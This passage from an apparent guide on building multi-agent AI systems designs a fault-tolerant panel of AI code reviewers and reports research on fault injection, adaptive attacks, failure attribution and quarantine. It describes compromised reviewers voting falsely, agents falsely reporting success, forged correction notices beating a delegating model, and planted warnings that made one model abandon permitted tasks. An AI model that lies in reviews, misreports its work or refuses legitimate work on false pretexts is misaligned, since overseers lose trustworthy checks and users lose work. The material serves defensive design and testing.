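*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists common faults beside the response a sound system should give. Writing down the expected response first keeps testers from accepting whatever happens. The company's list looks like this:

| Fault the company introduces | Expected response |
|---|---|
| A script that always approves replaces two reviewers | The other seven decide |
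| One reviewer receives only seven of the nine files | The hash comparison voids its vote |
| Three reviewers never answer | The change doesn't merge |
| The counter reports "merge" after five approvals | Another program notices and stops the merge |

The last test fails because nothing rechecks the count. The company adds a program on another machine that recounts the verdicts in the signed records before each merge. The company can also test the counter on every possible input. Each of the nine reviewers can approve, reject or stay silent, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, and a script can try them all in seconds. This isn't possible when the aggregator is a model, because it reads free text and nobody can list all its inputs.

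It is easy to test how the panel handles lying reviewers because the reviewers vote without seeing one another's answers. The company runs the panel once on 300 flawed changes and stores the votes. A script then changes the votes of two reviewers at a time to "merge", which covers all 36 possible pairs of liars without another model call. If instances read one another's answers, each case needs a full run because one lie can change what the others write.

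With seven approvals required, the company would expect these numbers of merges:

| Liars among the nine | Merges in 300 if errors are independent | Merges in 300 if 2% of flaws fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fewer than 0.01 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 16 | 17 |
| 6 | 81 | 73 |

Six merges with no liars would therefore suggest that the reviewers share a blind spot. With five or six liars, the two predictions are so close that a test using only heavy corruption would miss the blind spot. Those rows are still useful, because a result far from both predictions would mean the company is wrong about the reviewers' error rate or the counter.

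The position of a fault also matters, as it did in Huang and colleagues' chains and hierarchies. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 tests of agent teams, and in most of them the researchers deliberately lost, delayed or altered messages. On website administration tasks, a chain of agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash still succeeded 72% of the time when a tool's result went missing, but never when the finished evidence went missing on its way to the verifier. When a tool's result was lost, the agent could often look at the page again. It did so in 82 of 110 such runs in chains and hierarchies, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The 28 runs in which it didn't look again all failed.

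A layout that also sent the evidence directly to the deciding agent succeeded 94% of the time when the message to the verifier went missing. Across all faults, it succeeded in 53% of runs, compared with about 3% for the chain and the hierarchy. Much of that advantage comes from the test's design, because the faults at the handoff did not affect the direct route. An attacker who can reach both routes would remove the advantage.

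Testers should pay particular attention to faults that leave a message readable, because the system may not detect them. Among the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records, 21% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76% when part of a message was missing, and zero when the evidence arrived late or not at all. Some of these runs counted as failures despite a correct answer, because the tasks also required supporting evidence. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the results that tools returned to five agent setups. The setups passed 9.2 of 10 tests on average when the tool visibly failed, but fewer than five of 10 when it returned bad data.

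Incident records can suggest which faults to inject. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 software projects. It also varied whether a fault was permanent, temporary or recurring. A retry may fix a temporary fault, but a permanent one requires getting the information another way.

### What to compare each test with

Zhou and colleagues also ran every task without a fault, using the same interception software but having it pass messages on unchanged. They measured the damage only on tasks where the matching fault-free run had succeeded. They also excluded 318 of the 16,200 planned faults because the run ended before those faults could take effect.

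The company should also compare its faulty panel with a single instance, because a panel that lets through more than 10% of flawed changes does worse than one honest reviewer.

Some differences between runs are due to chance, as Wang and Mannby found when they repeated theirs, so the company runs the clean panel twice to see how much its verdicts vary without a fault. It then looks only at the changes on which the clean and faulty runs disagree. If eight flawed changes merge only in the faulty run and one merges only in the clean run, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 2⁹ = 3.9% of the time.

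### How many runs a rare failure needs

The 3/*n* limit that the company used for shared blind spots comes from the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, where *p* is the true failure rate. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 180 runs without a failure, the limit is 1.7%. Wang and Mannby give 2.0% because they use a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 with 3.7. Either way, 180 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in sixty. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs if none fails, about 4,700 if one does, and about 6,300 if two do.

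The cost of a run depends on the task. Wang and Mannby paid about 28 cents for each run that searched a store of files, so 3,000 such runs would cost about $840. At the price of Anthropic's Code Review, 3,000 runs would cost $45,000 to $75,000.

Repeating the same cases adds less information than it seems to. Suppose the company runs 300 changes ten times each, and the results for the same change have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for effective votes then gives

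3,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 545 effective runs,

and the limit rises to about 0.55%. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) used 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulty ones for each of 218 tasks, 6,814 runs in all. That measures each task fairly well, but there are still only 218 tasks from which to judge new ones.

### Attackers who adapt

These limits apply only to the attack tested. In Wang and Mannby's tests, when Codex delegated, repetition never worked and a forged correction notice always did. A builder who tested only repetition would have reported a failure rate below 2%.

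An attacker also chooses which attacks to submit rather than sampling them at random. Suppose one variant in a thousand gets past the panel. A fixed test of 180 variants has an 84% chance of missing every successful one. An attacker who tries 3,000 variants on a private copy of the panel has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and then submits only that one.

The company therefore gives its testers the voting rule, a copy of the panel and the reviewers' comments, and lets them revise their attacks. It reports how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. The testers start again after each new defence, because an old attack that now fails may work once someone adjusts it. Even then, a failed search shows only what these testers could do with this budget, not how often a better attacker could succeed.

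### Naming the instance and the step

*Failure attribution* means naming the instance and the step that caused a wrong output. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a failure has several such errors, they count the earliest as the cause.

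Three experts spent 84 hours labelling which agent and which step caused each failure, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o then attempted the same task. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, and the right step 14.2% of the time when it read one step at a time, but no single method achieved both figures.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on part of the benchmark, using simple prompts. The paper's percentages imply that that part contained 63 short logs, averaging nine steps, and 28 long ones, averaging 29.

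*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the best published result on the whole benchmark. Its system maps which steps used the results of earlier steps, marks suspicious steps, and traces where each error came from and what it affected. In one case, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent overlooked one film when comparing two lists, and the final answer was five instead of six. Using the map, the system traced the error to the comparison rather than to the retrieval or the final answer.

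| Method and test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5, short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5, long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2, all 184 failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2, Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The scores in the last row are higher because the cases are easier. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run if it then failed. This gives reliable labels, but real failures often contain several mistakes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also identifies cues in the benchmark that can help a judge find the inserted error without checking the work. For natural failures, a builder should expect the best methods to pick the wrong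 step about half the time.

An attribution is therefore a lead to investigate. Attribution is more useful across many failures. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, all three methods made many errors on individual cases but still identified the agent responsible for the most failures.

Voting also makes it harder to trace a fault to one reviewer. If all nine payment reviewers approve a flawed change, correcting any one of them leaves eight approvals and the change still merges, so no reviewer made a decisive error by the benchmark's definition. If exactly seven approve, the minimum needed to merge, all seven made a decisive error, and choosing the earliest would be arbitrary. The company should look for what the mistaken reviewers had in common, such as a model, a file or an instruction, and change it for all of them.

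### What to log

An output often can't be explained without its input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the outputs alone. On their own set of 220 failures, logging the inputs and the system's configuration raised the share of steps named correctly from 17% to 30%. The company logs the following for every step:

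- the step's number and the instance that took it
- everything that instance received, including its instructions and other instances' messages
- its output
- each tool call, with its arguments, result and status
- the models, prompts, tools and program versions in use

The record should show what the receiver got, because something between the sender and the receiver may have altered the message. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), a judge that read the logs attributed 97 of 102 failures to the model, although the path between the model and the tool had caused more than half of them.

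The company also has to know who assigned each task. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes records that both the parent and the child instance must sign, so an intruder who steals the child's key can't forge an order from the parent.

### Testing a suspected cause

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished log isn't enough to tell whether a step caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. The remedy is to restore the system to its state just before the suspected step, correct that step and rerun the rest. Adding such reruns raised Chen and colleagues' step accuracy only from 30% to 33%.

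One successful rerun proves little, since the system might have succeeded anyway. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore repeats a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. For example, the company could run the panel ten times with a suspicious comment in the code and ten times without it. If the flawed change merges nine times with the comment and once without it, the comment very probably affects the decision. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether the proposed fix works on replay, and notes that an effective fix need not act on the earliest cause.

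Responsibility also depends on who was supposed to catch the error. Chen and colleagues blame a verifier if its job was to catch an earlier mistake and it didn't. By that rule, when a reviewer misses a rounding error and the recalculation program misses it too, the program is at fault. Zhang and colleagues would instead blame the earliest mistake that could have been corrected. The company records both faults because it may need to fix both.

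*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: flaws in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and missing or faulty verification. The company can use these groups to decide what kind of repair a failure needs. For example, it changes the instructions if they never mention refunds, repairs the channel if an objection gets lost on its way to the counter, and adds a check if nobody ran a test.

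These labels don't establish a cause, since verification failures also appear in many successful runs. The classification also comes from systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise only with separate owners or private information. Such failures could occur among the three firms that share a codebase. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed runs of systems that debate. Problems with correcting errors and reaching a consensus outweighed isolated first-round mistakes. Many of these problems appeared only after agents had seen their peers' answers, so a log that starts with the final round would miss where they began.

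Qi and colleagues observe that even a correct diagnosis rarely leads to a structural improvement. The company turns each confirmed fault into a fault-injection test that every new version must pass.

### Quarantine

*Quarantine* means cutting a suspect instance off from the decision while keeping its records. The company cancels the reviewer's access, blocks its messages and stops counting its votes, so the reviewer counts as not approving.

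If the company suspects a provider, it has to quarantine three reviewers at once. The six that remain can't produce seven approvals, so merges stop. Lowering the threshold to four of six would be dangerous, because a flawed change would merge 5.2% of the time if two of the six were compromised. The company instead names three standby reviewers from a fourth provider in advance and measures their error rates as it does the other reviewers'.

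The company also reexamines past merges. Removing the compromised reviewer's vote would have blocked a merge only if the change had exactly seven approvals, including that reviewer's. If the compromised reviewer approved everything and the other eight erred independently, about 15% of the sound changes that merged had exactly seven approvals. The company checks all merges with exactly seven approvals first.

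The suspect instance must not steer the repair. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a failing agent can only choose a reason for the failure from a fixed list, and the planner never receives the agent's text. The planner then repairs the plan with a fixed set of operations, and a program checks the result against rules set beforehand. With GPT-5.6-sol, this design blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 35.0% for an undefended system and 69.8% for an earlier defence. It also completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.3% for the earlier defence.

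This protects only the repair, and an agent that falsely reports success never triggers one. Mallick and colleagues therefore added a model that checks each output, which raised the share of blocked attacks from 86.6% to 96.8% in a further test. The payment reviewers can report "file missing", "input too long" or "out of time", and a program then selects the next step.

### Rerunning and undoing

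A rerun should start a fresh instance from the original question and files, without the suspect instance's summary. Investigators can use the log to find every later step that used the faulty result, and they should rerun those steps too. A fresh context doesn't help if the new instance reads the same poisoned file. Zhou and colleagues found that recovery failed when the fault had reached every available source of the evidence.

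The company reruns a reviewer only when the log shows a fault, regardless of the verdict. If it reran every reviewer that rejected a change and used the new verdict, an honest reviewer would miss a flaw 19% of the time (10% + 90% × 10%) instead of 10%. With two compromised reviewers, a flawed change would then merge in 0.37% of cases instead of 0.02%.

After a bad merge, the company can restore the old code in minutes, but that doesn't bring back money the new code has already sent. It therefore applies each change to only 1% of transactions at first and holds payments to new recipients for a day. The hold annoys some customers, but without it the money may be gone before the company can stop the payment. When the company withdraws a change, it recalculates every transaction since the merge and reviews any later changes that build on the withdrawn one.

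### Deciding what doubt leads to

Someone has to decide before an incident whether the system should refuse, fall back on a default or ask a human when it is in doubt. Refusing is safest against theft, but it lets an attacker stop work by creating doubt. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) planted false warnings in agents' tasks. GPT-5.4 abandoned 27% of the tasks even though labels correctly stated where the warnings came from, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash abandoned none. The company therefore lets a warning stop a merge only if a program can confirm it against a record that the programmer's account can't change.

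| Doubt | Response | Effect on the payment review |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer doesn't answer | Default: no approval | The change needs seven of the other eight |
| A signed record doesn't match the files | Void the vote and use a standby reviewer | The verdict comes later |
| Fewer than seven reviewers approve | Refuse, and send a third rejection to a human | The programmer can revise the change twice |
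| A provider seems compromised | Quarantine its three reviewers | Merges stop until the standbys take over |
| An urgent repair arrives during a stop | Two humans decide | The repair can merge without the panel |

Human attention is limited too. If honest reviewers err independently each time, about one sound change in 6,700 is normally rejected a third time, compared with about 14% when two reviewers are obstructing. The company treats a sudden rise in third rejections as a sign of attack and investigates the reviewers. If the queue fills up, further changes wait, because merging them by default would let an attacker get code through by keeping the humans busy.
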